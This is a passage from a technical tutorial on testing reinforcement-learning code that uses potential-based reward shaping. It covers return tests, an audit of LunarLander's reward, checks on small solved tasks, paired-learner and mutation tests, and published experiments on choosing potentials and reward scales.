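                k[i], received[i] = (k[i] + 1) % len(copies[i]), []
        resetting = over & (mode == AutoresetMode.NEXT_STEP)
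```

The script contains the true states, rewards and endings, so this test needs no `Tap`. One hundred calls play every generated episode at least once, because the longest script takes 80 steps and three resets.

The `@example` line adds an input that is always tried before the random ones, according to Hypothesis' *API Reference*. Here that input is a truncated episode followed by a terminated one. Inputs that triggered past bugs in the project are good candidates for further examples.

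When a test fails, Hypothesis searches for a simpler input that also fails. In one of its tutorials, a test asserts that every integer from 0 to 200 is below 50, and Hypothesis reports 50, the smallest counterexample. For a wrapper that uses the wrong last observation, the reported input would probably be a truncated episode of one step, which is much easier to debug than a long training log.

The Hypothesis documentation warns against returning early from a test when an input is unsuitable, because Hypothesis counts that as a pass. Its `assume()` function discards the input instead. For example, a test about truncation should use `assume()` to discard scripts in which every episode terminates.

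The scripted test checks only the wrapper, so it would miss a clipping step or normaliser added elsewhere. The project still needs a return test on the complete training program. Breaking the code on purpose, for instance by putting a ClipReward wrapper outside the shaping, is also a useful way to confirm that the test fails.

### Auditing LunarLander

The return test can also show whether an existing environment contains potential-based shaping. In LunarLander, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. On each step, the environment scores the new state and rewards the agent with the change in score, which looks like shaping with the score as the potential.

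The source settles two questions that have to come before the test. In *lunar_lander.py*, from OpenAI's Gym, the library that Gymnasium continues, the score and reward are:

```
score  = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × |tilt| + 10 per leg on the ground
reward = new score − old score − fuel
```

Gymnasium's LunarLander rewards the change in a score between steps but leaves out the discount factor. The code also replaces the whole reward with −100 when the lander crashes or flies out of view, and with +100 when it comes to rest, so the last change in score is never added. Plangym's faster version uses the same reward code.

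The documentation alone could have misled an auditor. An older version of the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page calls the ±100 "an additional reward", while the current version says that it replaces the final step's reward.

The `reset` method takes one hidden step with the engines off, then stores the score and returns the observation from that step, so the agent's first reward correctly subtracts the score of its starting state.

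For the audit, the base reward is minus the fuel cost on ordinary steps, and the ±100 on the last step of a terminated episode:

```python
def score(s):
    s = np.asarray(s, dtype=np.float64)
    return (-100 * np.hypot(s[0], s[1]) - 100 * np.hypot(s[2], s[3])
            - 100 * abs(s[4]) + 10 * s[6] + 10 * s[7])

fuel = [0, 0.03, 0.3, 0.03]                       # cost of each action

env = gym.make("LunarLander-v3")
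s, _ = env.reset(seed=0)
phi, base, received, over = [score(s)], [], [], False
while not over:
    a = env.action_space.sample()
    s, r, terminated, truncated, _ = env.step(a)
    phi.append(score(s))
    base.append(r if terminated else -fuel[a])
    received.append(r)
    over = terminated or truncated

return_test(phi, base, received, gamma=0.99, keep_last=not terminated)   # fails
```

The environment computes the score in float64 but returns observations in float32, so the float32 tolerance is the right one.

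For an episode that terminates after T steps, the error can be worked out from the source. With Φ as the score, the difference between the two returns is:

```
−Φ(s_0)  +  γ^{T−2} Φ(s_{T−1})  +  (1 − γ) Σ γ^{t−1} Φ(s_t)          t = 1 … T−2
```

The terms after −Φ(s_0) are an error. Their weights add up to 1, so the error is a weighted average of the scores along the flight. The lander starts with a score of about −141 from its height alone, so the difference should be about 141. If the average score is −80, the actual difference is about 61. The error depends on the lander's route, so the reward for the change in score can affect which policy is best.

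Leaving out the discount factor causes a per-step error that is sizable compared with the rest of the reward. At γ = 0.99 and a score of −100, it lowers the reward by 1 on every step, while firing the main engine lowers it by 0.3.

Running the audit with γ = 1 separates the two causes. If the program also passes `max_episode_steps=20` to `gym.make`, most episodes will stop at the time limit. The test should pass on those episodes because the changes in score telescope when there is no discounting. It still fails on terminated episodes, by Φ(s_{T−1}), because the last change in score is missing.

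LunarLander isn't broken, because the task depends on the score and the documentation doesn't state that the score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The lander gets +100 for coming to rest anywhere, on the pad or not. With γ = 1, resting level with the pad but half a unit to its side lowers the score by 50 points, which makes the pad the better place to land. Correct potential-based shaping would remove this preference, and the best policy would be to land wherever fuel and time allow.

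Someone who adds their own shaping to LunarLander should therefore treat its entire reward as the base reward. The return test will pass if the new wrapper is correct. Replacing the built-in score with a properly discounted version would change the task and its benchmark results. LunarLander counts as solved at 200 points, and moving from the top of the screen to a standstill on the pad earns about 100 to 140 points, according to a comment in Plangym's source.

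## Tests on small solved problems and on paired learners

The return test checks only rewards. A learner can receive correct rewards and still compute wrong targets, leave the potential out of its target network, or choose actions by a rule whose choices change when all the values in a state shift by the same amount. With a value offset, the rewards contain no shaping term, so the return test has nothing to check.

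Learners are hard to test directly because nobody knows the correct values for most tasks, which software testers call the oracle problem. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing trained policies, describes one way around it called metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how the results of two runs must be related without knowing either result. Such relations follow from shaping theory. Another way is to test on a very small task, where a few lines of code can compute the correct values.

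### Solving a small task with and without shaping

Value iteration finds the optimal values by starting from 0 and repeatedly replacing each state's value with the best available reward plus discounted next value. Here are the results for the three-state task:

| Sweep | V(s0), V(s1), V(s2) without shaping | With shaping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 2.5, 2.2, 2 | −2.5, −2.2, 8 |
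| 2 | 0, 9, 10 | 4.48, 4, 2 | −4.48, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 8.1, 9, 10 | 6.1, 4, 2 | 2, 5, 8 |

After the third sweep, the values stop changing and the differences equal the potentials. A test that stopped after two sweeps would fail correct code. If the largest change in a sweep is δ, the remaining error is at most γδ/(1 − γ), which is 99δ at γ = 0.99.

The code below checks that Q* shifts by −Φ(s), that the value of a fixed policy shifts by −Φ(s), and that the same actions are best in both tasks.

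```python
def q_star(P, R, gamma):                          # P, R: [state, action, next state]
    Q = np.zeros(P.shape[:2])
    while True:
        new = (P * (R + gamma * Q.max(axis=1))).sum(axis=2)
        if not np.abs(new - Q).max() >= 1e-10:    # also stops on NaN
            return new
        Q = new

def v_policy(P, R, pi, gamma):                    # pi: probability of each action
    move = np.einsum("sa,sat->st", pi, P)
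    reward = np.einsum("sa,sat,sat->s", pi, P, R)
    return np.linalg.solve(np.eye(len(P)) - gamma * move, reward)

def exact_test(P, base, shaped, phi, pi, gamma, tol=1e-6):
    q, qs = q_star(P, base, gamma), q_star(P, shaped, gamma)
    assert np.abs(qs - (q - phi[:, None])).max() <= tol
    v, vs = v_policy(P, base, pi, gamma), v_policy(P, shaped, pi, gamma)
    assert np.abs(vs - (v - phi)).max() <= tol
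    gap, gaps = (x.max(axis=1, keepdims=True) - x for x in (q, qs))
    assert (gaps[gap <= tol] <= 3 * tol).all()
    assert (gap[gaps <= tol] <= 3 * tol).all()
```

γ must be below 1. A terminal state leads only to itself with reward 0, and its entry in `phi` is 0.

The last two lines allow for ties, because rounding can separate two equal values. If a grid has two equally short routes, `argmax` may pick one in the base task and the other in the shaped task. The test therefore accepts an action that is best in one task if its value is within 3 × `tol` of the best value in the other.

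The shaped rewards must come from the real code, not from a second copy of the formula. The test can run several episodes in a row in a small simulator, through all the project's wrappers, and record the reward for each move. Rewards don't depend on transition probabilities, so the simulator can favour moves it hasn't made yet. It should run without a time limit. If the same move earns two different rewards, the test has already found a fault, such as a running divisor or a potential kept from an earlier episode.

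A few hundred random tasks with about eight states and three actions are enough for routine use. To reduce an error from 10 to 10⁻¹⁰, value iteration needs about 240 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 2,500 at γ = 0.99, and each sweep covers only 192 transitions.

A useful special case is Φ = V*, which makes the shaped task's optimal values 0 everywhere, as the notes *Reward Shaping* point out. In the three-state task, the potentials become 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped reward is then 0 for each of the three moves on the finishing path and −2.71 for going back, which is easy to check by eye.

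### Why matching policies are not enough

If the Q* check passes for every state and action, the average shaping term of every action is correct, and so is the shift in every policy's value. Checking only V* or the best actions can miss errors. For example, if a bug adds 2 to the reward for going from s2 back to s0, returning has a Q-value of 1.29. This is still below the 2 for finishing, so V* and the best policy stay the same. But the Q-value for returning is wrong by 2, and the value of circling forever from s0 rises from −2 to 3.98.

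In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress scores as potentials. They check the theory on a small task in which the agent moves from s0 to s1 and then to a terminal state s2, and receives a reward of 1 on the last move. It can also "stay", which gives a reward of −0.1 and puts it back in s0. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

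Their published values nevertheless suggest a fault. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere except at the terminal state, where it is 0, shaping should lower V*(s0) from 0.9 to −0.1. They report 0.71, which equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, the value you get if the terminal potential stays at 1. They describe the extra 0.81 as a vanishing tail, but it vanishes only if the episode never ends.

This does not matter for any of their four potentials. But with potentials of 0 at s0 and s1 and −2 at s2, the same calculation would give finishing a value of 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. Going back and forth between s0 and s1 forever would be worth −0.47, so the best policy would never finish. A check on the size of the shift fails for all of these potentials except those that are 0 at s2.

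The small task must also include everything the potential depends on. Hounwanou and colleagues' full method uses a language model to divide the task into subgoals, and Φ(s, g) scores progress towards the current subgoal g. Their shaping term is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). If the subgoal changes to g′ when the agent reaches s′, the next shaping term subtracts Φ(s′, g′), which doesn't cancel Φ(s′, g). If a completed subgoal scores 1 and a new one scores 0, the agent keeps a discounted bonus of 1 for each subgoal it completes. Replacing γΦ(s′, g) with γΦ(s′, g′) would fix this. Their three-state task has no subgoals, and they switched shaping off in their training runs, so neither experiment could reveal the problem.

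The Q* check can also miss errors, because it averages over next states. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, errors of +1 and −1 in their shaping terms cancel. The return test catches these errors because it checks individual episodes.

### Loading the solution into the learner

Solved tasks can also test the learner. The test sets the learner's values to Q* − Φ, gives it each transition once with updates turned off, and records the temporal-difference errors. Every error must be 0 in a deterministic task, but if transitions are random, the errors for each action in each state must average 0 when weighted by the transition probabilities.

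For the three-state task, the errors are:

```
s0 to s1:       2.5 + 0.9 × 4   − 6.1     = 0
s1 to s2:       2.2 + 0.9 × 2   − 4       = 0
s2 to the end:  2               − 2       = 0
s2 to s0:      −6.2 + 0.9 × 6.1 − (−0.71) = 0
```

A learner with a value offset has the same numbers in its network f and receives the base rewards. If its target network lacks the offset, the error for the move from s1 to s2 is 0.9 × 2 − (4 + 5) = −7.2. If the learner uses a table value of 8 for the terminal state, the error for finishing is 7.2.

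The list should include a transition cut off by a time limit. If the learner bootstraps there, the error must still be 0. If the shaping code sets the last potential to 0 anyway, the move from s1 to s2 gives an error of −7.2, as in the section on time limits.

The test can then run action selection in each state, first with Q* loaded and then with Q* − Φ. A rule that accepts any action with a value above 5 accepts both actions at s2 under Q* and neither under Q* − Φ.

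This takes one pass over the transitions. A deep network can't easily be set to exact values, but a single linear layer with a one-hot state input can. Using the linear layer tests the same target and action code, but not the deep network.

### Loops, when the potential is unknown

An auditor can test shaping code or a learned reward without knowing its potential. If the shaping can be switched off, subtracting the unshaped reward from the shaped reward gives F for each move. If F is potential-based, its discounted sum around a closed loop of L steps starting at s_0 is (γ^L − 1)Φ(s_0), so dividing the sum by γ^L − 1 gives Φ(s_0). The code passes if all loops starting at the same state give the same value.

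Suppose the agent in the three-state task can also wait at s0. Waiting has a shaping term of −0.2, which implies that s0 has a potential of −0.2/−0.1 = 2. One lap from s0 has a discounted shaping sum of −0.542, which implies the same potential, −0.542/−0.271 = 2. The faulty bonus of 3 for each step up gives 0 for waiting and 5.7 for a lap, so the implied potentials are 0 and −21.0, and this mismatch reveals the fault. Checking a single loop would never reveal it, because any rewards around one loop fit some potential.

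The size of the total shaping reward around a loop is a poor guide to whether the shaping is correct. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out the case of an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which takes six actions including turns. The total is at most about 0.06 with correct shaping and up to 0.118 with a bonus that doesn't penalise retreat. Both look negligible, yet none of their 20 runs with the second bonus learned the task. Comparing the potentials implied by different loops distinguishes the two. With correct shaping, turning on the spot four times at the start gives 0.039, which implies the right potential of −1. The faulty bonus gives nothing for turning, which implies a potential of 0, but its back-and-forth loop implies about −2 if it gives 0.118.

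The loop must return to the same state in every respect that affects the potential, including direction, speed and any current subgoal. If the state includes the time, no loop can return to its starting state.

Jenner and colleagues explain when such checks prove that a reward difference is potential-based. In physics, a force that comes from a potential does the same work along every path between two points. They develop a discounted version of this theory, in which the shaping term corresponds to the gradient of Φ. Bounded rewards come from a bounded potential exactly when all infinite paths from the same state have the same return. When finite paths are compared, they must have the same start state, end state and length, because discounting depends on the number of steps.

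The shortest such comparison uses two moves in a grid. Going right and then down should give the same discounted sum of shaping rewards as going down and then right. Jenner and colleagues call this pair of paths a diamond. Suppose the start, right, lower and diagonal cells have potentials of 1, 3, 4 and 6. With γ = 0.9, potential-based shaping gives 0.81 × 6 − 1 = 3.86 on both paths. A bonus equal to any rise in potential fails this test, because it gives 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 for going right first and 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 for going down first.

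Checking all diamonds (pairs of different two-step paths with the same start and end) is enough if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. Walls often prevent this. The three-state task has no diamonds, so the bonus of 3 passes the check because there are no paths to compare.

A least-squares fit is more general. It looks for potentials that satisfy F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on all recorded moves at once:

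```python
def fit_potential(moves, gamma, n):               # moves: (s, s_next, F)
    A, b = np.zeros((len(moves), n)), np.zeros(len(moves))
    for row, (s, s_next, f) in enumerate(moves):
        A[row, s] -= 1
        if s_next is not None:                    # None: terminal, potential 0
            A[row, s_next] += gamma
        b[row] = f
    phi = np.linalg.lstsq(A, b, rcond=None)[0]
    return phi, b - A @ phi                       # the second must be all zeros
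```

Fitting a potential to the four moves of the three-state task recovers the values 2, 5 and 8 with no error. With the bonus of 3, no potential fits exactly, and the largest error is 2.02.

The fit needs more independent equations than unknown potentials; otherwise it will always succeed. Jenner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent starts at 0 on the number line and can only move further away, so only one path leads to each number. Every reward function then fits some potential, but that potential may be unbounded, and the two directions may still have different returns.

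The auditor also needs the shaping switch. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward function on a finite task splits into potential-based shaping and a remainder, so the auditor can't tell from a fit to the total reward which part the designer added as shaping.

If the switch can turn off the base reward instead, another test is to solve the task with shaping alone. Jenner and colleagues show that shaping is harmless across all the dynamics considered only if, under shaping alone, every action in a state has the same optimal Q-value. At s2, finishing gives −8 and returning gives −6.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −8. If the code clips the shaping terms to the range from −1 to 1, the values differ, with finishing giving −1 and returning giving 2.62.

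### Two learners on the same transitions

Wiewiora's proof, extended to networks with a value offset, gives a test that works on real tasks. One learner receives shaped rewards, and the other has the offset and receives the processed base rewards. Both start with the same weights f and see the same recorded transitions in the same order:

```python
for n, (s, a, base, shaped, s_next, ends) in enumerate(transitions):
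    e1 = shaped_learner.update(s, a, shaped, s_next, ends)
    e2 = offset_learner.update(s, a, base, s_next, ends)
    assert abs(e1 - e2) <= tol, f"errors differ at update {n}"
    assert weights_match(shaped_learner, offset_learner, tol), f"weights, {n}"
```

The test passes if the two learners' errors and weights of f agree after every update. For a table, each of the shaped learner's entries plus Φ(s) must equal the initialised learner's matching entry. The test needs two updates per transition, and a few hundred transitions are enough if they include terminations, truncations and resets.

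Comparing the two learners' errors before their weights helps to locate a fault. If the errors differ, the fault is in the rewards or targets. If the errors agree but the weights don't, it is in the update, for example because the learning rates differ or the optimiser is training Φ as well. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) injected fifteen faults into simulators and found that paired comparisons detected every fault but did not identify the physical constraint it violated. Those faults were in the physics, not the shaping, but a single comparison of final weights would have the same weakness.

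The learners can then choose their own actions. Each gets its own copy of the simulator and its own random number generators, with the same seeds as the other learner's. Exploration, replay sampling and the simulator should have separate generators, because one extra draw from a shared generator would shift all later draws. The test stops at the first different action and prints the values of the best two actions at that point. If the values are equal up to rounding, the learners broke a tie differently. If one is clearly better, there is a fault in action selection.

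Once the paired learners take different actions, comparing them step by step is no longer useful. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that chaotic motion limited long comparisons between releases of a simulated double pendulum, even without a learner. Comparing average learning curves is no substitute. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used ten runs of 3 million steps per condition, and one difference of 0.27 in average success over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only just significant (p = 0.0499), so a coding fault with a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

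### What tolerance still means something

Paired tabular learners can be tested for exact equality early in training. If γ and the learning rate are both 0.5 and all rewards and potentials are whole numbers below 10, float64 can represent every value in the first 20 updates exactly, so the two learners' errors must match to the last bit.

With networks, the two learners can differ for several more reasons. f + Φ rounds differently from f, and in float32, adjacent numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. Potentials of about 10 therefore suit this test better than the large ones in the return test. Parallel sums on a graphics processor can also vary slightly between runs. If the networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, both learners need the same random numbers for it.

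Some components can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a constant, by default 10⁻⁸. If a gradient should be 0 but rounding makes it 10⁻⁷, Adam's first step is still about 91% of its full size. Rounding may also cause prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large errors, to draw a different transition. Double DQN, which chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another, may choose a different action when two are tied.

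The most useful configuration is float64 on one processor thread, with plain gradient descent and a fixed list of transitions. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is then realistic for errors of ordinary size, and the faults described here usually change an error by 0.1 or more. Copying the shaped learner's weights and optimiser state into the other learner after each comparison stops rounding differences from building up. The copy should leave out the target network so that the test still covers that network's refresh schedule.

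With the project's own optimiser and float32, a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ on the errors of the first few updates is still enough to tell these faults from rounding. The test should switch off reward normalisation that includes the shaping term and any limits on f + Φ, because both break the equality for reasons other than rounding. Raising the tolerance until a program with either component passes would also hide the faults.

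### Breaking the code on purpose

A test suite that always passes may be unable to detect faults. Mutation testing checks this by deliberately inserting faults and counting how many the tests catch. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived such faults for deep reinforcement learning from real ones. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) also used higher-order mutants, which contain more than one fault. These matter for shaping because two faults can cancel each other out, as when both the shaping and the bootstrap use the wrong last observation.

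The table below shows the results of the tests for eight faults in the three-state task. The last column gives the temporal-difference errors of the shaped and offset learners at the first update where they differ, with f = 0 everywhere.

| Fault | Return test | Solve both tasks | Load the solution | Fit a potential | Paired learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to ±1 after shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 and 2.5 |
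| γ = 1 in the shaping term | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 and 2.5 |
| Terminal potential left at 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9.2 and 2 |
| Potential of 8 kept after a reset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | −3.5 and 2.5 |
| Last potential zeroed at a time limit, learner bootstraps | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | −5 and 2.2 |
| Replay recomputes only Φ(s′) | No | No | No | No | 3.1 and 2.1 |
| Offset missing from the target network | No | No | Yes | No | 2.5 and −2 |
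| Action rule depends on absolute Q-values | No | No | Yes | No | Errors agree, actions differ |

The entries assume that the recorded moves include every kind of ending and the first move after a reset. The exception is the simulator for solving both tasks, which has no time limit and so never triggers the time-limit fault. The fit detects that fault because the shaping term for the move from s1 to s2 is −5 when the time limit ends the episode there and 2.2 otherwise, and no potential gives both values. The fit also detects the terminal fault, because it fixes the terminal potential at 0. Checking loops alone would miss the terminal fault, because no loop passes through a terminal state.

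The replay fault appears only if the potential changes between storing a transition and replaying it. In the table, the potentials of s1 and s2 rise from 5 and 8 to 6 and 9, and the offset learner uses the new values throughout. The return test checks the stored rewards, so it misses any that the learner recomputes later.

An automated version can check that the suite fails for every fault:

```python
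@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", FAULTS)
def test_fault_is_caught(fault):
    with fault(), pytest.raises(AssertionError):
        run_tests()
```

An injected fault counts as caught only if a test raises `AssertionError`, so a crash doesn't count. Each fault must change at least one reward, target or action. For example, moving the clipping has no effect if no reward reaches the limit, so no test should fail.

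Continuous integration, which runs tests automatically whenever someone changes the code, can take the fast tests first:

| When | What to run | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Solved tasks, loaded solutions, potential fits and scripted return tests | Seconds |
| Every merge | Return test on the full program; paired learners in float64 | A few minutes |
| Every night | Paired learners with the project's own network and optimiser; all injected faults | Minutes to hours |

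The random tasks should use fixed seeds on every commit, so that a failure points to the latest change. A nightly job should run them with new seeds and print those seeds. Any seed that exposes a fault should be added to the fixed set.

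## Telling a coding fault from a poorly chosen potential

A program can pass every test in the last two sections and still learn badly, because the tests check only that shaping preserves the task. Someone with a bad training curve therefore has to decide whether to keep looking for a bug, replace the potential or change the reward scale. Several experiments show how much the potential and the reward scale affect learning even when the shaping formula is right.

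### Two potentials for the same crossing

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening divides the grid. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agents trained with PPO for 3 million steps, saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 window of cells and had no memory.

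One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the wall or lava. Including the control conditions, there were 160 runs, with 10 seeds per condition, and the main comparisons were pre-registered. The table shows the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
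| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives with either view (corrected p-values from 0.007 to 0.0499), while the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. In the 7×7 runs that Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined, 88% of timeouts occurred before the agent had crossed the lava line. The shortest path leads through the opening, but the straight line may lead to the edge of the lava. With the 7×7 view, 23.1% of episodes under the straight-line potential timed out without crossing, compared with 6.1% under the shortest-path potential.

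On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential slowed learning significantly (p = 0.002), though final success was almost the same, at 0.93 compared with 0.96. The shortest-path potential had an average success rate of 0.65, but no single run ended near that figure. Three of its ten runs never learned and timed out in almost every training episode, while the other seven ended with success rates of 0.94 to 1.00.

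The control was Khabibullaev and Dandekar's non-telescoping bonus, which doesn't penalize the agent for retreating. In its 20 runs, no agent learned either task, and the trained agents went in loops in nearly every episode.

The early death rate on LavaCrossing can mislead a programmer looking for a coding fault. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. This rise is expected when the terminal potential is zero and all others are negative, though a programmer might mistake it for the effect of a sign error. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for the best step forward. Agents trained with the faulty bonus had the lowest death rate, 7.7%, presumably because they were looping instead.

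### The failures that nobody has explained

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the small positive reward that a negative potential gives on every step. They added 1 to all non-terminal potentials, which makes this reward negative, and trained ten new agents with the same ten seeds. Two of the ten still never learned, and the trained agents looped about as often as before. The per-step reward alone therefore doesn't explain the failures.

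The failures may also have occurred because the critic could not learn V − Φ from a 5×5 view, or because VecNormalize gave the shaping an unhelpful scale. Khabibullaev and Dandekar acknowledge that the shaped and unshaped critics match only approximately under VecNormalize, but they did not test whether it caused the failures.

The reward scale is worth testing because, by a rough calculation, the first successes may count less than half as much in the shaped run as in an unshaped run with very few successes. An agent that stays at its starting distance gets about 0.01 per step from the original shortest-path potential. Over a full episode, VecNormalize's running total rises to 0.96, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the wrapper multiplies every reward by about 4. In the unshaped run, the normalised goal reward reaches the default clipping limit of 10. This difference may not be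 what stopped the agents from learning, though.

Two experiments could narrow down the cause. One would divide the base reward by a fixed number and leave the shaping term unnormalised. If only this change stopped the failures, the scale would be the more likely cause. The other would give the critic the shortest-path distance as an extra input, and if only that worked, the more likely cause would be the critic's limited view.

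### A constant can decide whether shaping helps

Müller and Kudenko studied a mismatch between the potential and the initial Q-values that no return test can detect. When every Q-value starts at Q0, the first update for a non-terminal move raises that action's value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q0. A potential can rank the states correctly and still fail this condition.

In the three-state task with Q0 = 0, the first target for finishing at s2 is 2 and the first target for going back is −6.2, so the learner soon ranks finishing higher. With Q0 = 10, the target for finishing is still 2, because nothing follows a terminal state, but the target for going back is −6.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 2.8. The learner therefore ranks going back higher at first, although the shaping code is correct. Subtracting 10 from the three potentials changes the targets to 12 and 3.8, so finishing ranks higher again.

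Müller and Kudenko add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to every non-terminal potential, which raises the shaped reward by b on steps between non-terminal states. They set b = (1 − γ)Q0 − r, where Q0 is the initial Q-value and r is the usual base reward per step. Q0 and r then no longer affect which of these steps look good at first.

They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent converged within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values. The other settings showed no improvement, even though the potential ranked every state perfectly.

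With a reward of −1 per step, only the matching b helped, but some runs converged very quickly and others not at all. For Q0 = 0, the matching b is 1, which lowers all the potentials by 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when a time limit ends an episode, so an agent that ran out of time received a shaping reward of about 20. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Setting the potential to 0 at a time limit is correct unless the learner bootstraps there, in which case the large constant makes the error about 19 each time an episode is cut off.

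The constant b also affected deep Q-learning. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, values of b up to 0 led to faster learning than no shaping, and positive values left performance close to zero. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so the agent immediately receives a reward of about 100 for dropping the pole. An untrained network's value estimates don't reflect that this reward only offsets earlier losses. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point per step, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

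### Even the optimal value function may not help

The ideal potential is usually unknown, but Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, used a trading game with a known solution. A PPO agent plays a broker who trades with a better-informed client. Their potential was the optimal value function of a version of the game without limits on trading speed. The expected shaped reward therefore fell with the squared distance between the agent's action and that version's best action, which should make it easy to learn from.

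Shaping gave no reliable improvement. Over five pairs of runs, it raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in only three pairs. The unshaped agents were far from optimal, with an average payoff of about −6 or −7, compared with 0.13 for the known solution.

Wong and Campajola looked for the cause of their poor policies in a useful order. They checked the reward formula numerically and confirmed that the time step was small enough. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the known solution, which it did well, though only in a simpler version of the game. Finally, they compared the critic's ranking of two nearby actions in each of 120 states with the ranking from full simulations. The rankings agreed in only 51.7% of cases, little better than chance. Inaccurate ranking by the critic is therefore a plausible cause of the poor policies,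 though the experiment doesn't prove it.

In another test, multiplying the original reward by 100 lowered the payoff in every run, by 29 on average, although it doesn't change the optimal policy. Shaping had raised the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75%, so differences between shaped and unshaped runs can partly reflect reward scale, even when neither uses a normaliser.

### Humanoid running and later robot studies

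In an earlier robotics experiment, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found a benefit other than faster learning. For *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, they trained a simulated humanoid to run. They started with a basic reward for following speed commands and added terms for upright posture, body height and leg position, either directly or as potentials. They ran each version ten times and compared the versions using only the basic reward.

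Potentials sped up learning only slightly, but the results varied less between runs, with a final variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential versions were far less sensitive to the change. However, the direct terms kept the robot closer to their targets. With a target height of 0.60 metres, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct terms and 0.639 metres with potentials.

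Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term but trained PPO with 0.99, because discounting the potentials made training less stable. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. Their bonus equals correct shaping plus a direct reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′), so a return test would fail on their code. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this extra reward is only a tenth of the tuned potential, which may help explain why the weights mattered so little.

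Müller and Kudenko's analysis suggests why the correct formula might have trained badly. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ gets a negative shaping term. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, that threshold is about 0.01. The humanoid's controller acts 100 times a second, so many of its steps may raise the potential by less than that. Negative potentials instead reward small steps backwards.

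Later work is mixed. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) mentions potential-based rewards as a way to make reward terms easier to shape. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) avoids much of the tuning by using only a few reward terms, while earlier projects often used more than 20. *MAPL* (2026), which learns locomotion rewards from preferences, did substantially worse without a potential-difference term, but adding the term to two other learned rewards often caused early plateaus or unstable training. In one comparison in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, automated potential-based shaping slightly destabilised learning and led to a suboptimal result.

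The learning curves in these papers can't show whether poor learning came from the potential, the reward scale or the code. A suboptimal final policy might result from a fault that changed the task or from too little training.

### What to log

Four quantities make a bad curve much easier to interpret:

| Quantity | How to record it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted shaping sum, by type of episode end | Subtract the processed base reward from the received reward and discount with the learner's γ | −Φ(s_0) at terminations, plus γ^T Φ(s_T) at time limits where the learner bootstraps |
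| Share of clipped rewards | Count clipping of the base reward and of the shaped reward separately | No clipping of the shaped reward |
| Reward scale over time | Log the normaliser's divisor and the standard deviation of received rewards | No sudden jumps, and similar values with and without shaping |
| Unshaped evaluation return | Run separate episodes and score them with the original base reward | A rise as the agent learns |

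If the program normalises rewards after shaping, the first row needs two versions. One uses the rewards before normalisation. The other uses the normalised rewards minus the base rewards, with the base rewards divided by the same divisors. If only the second version differs from the expected value, the normaliser is causing the error.

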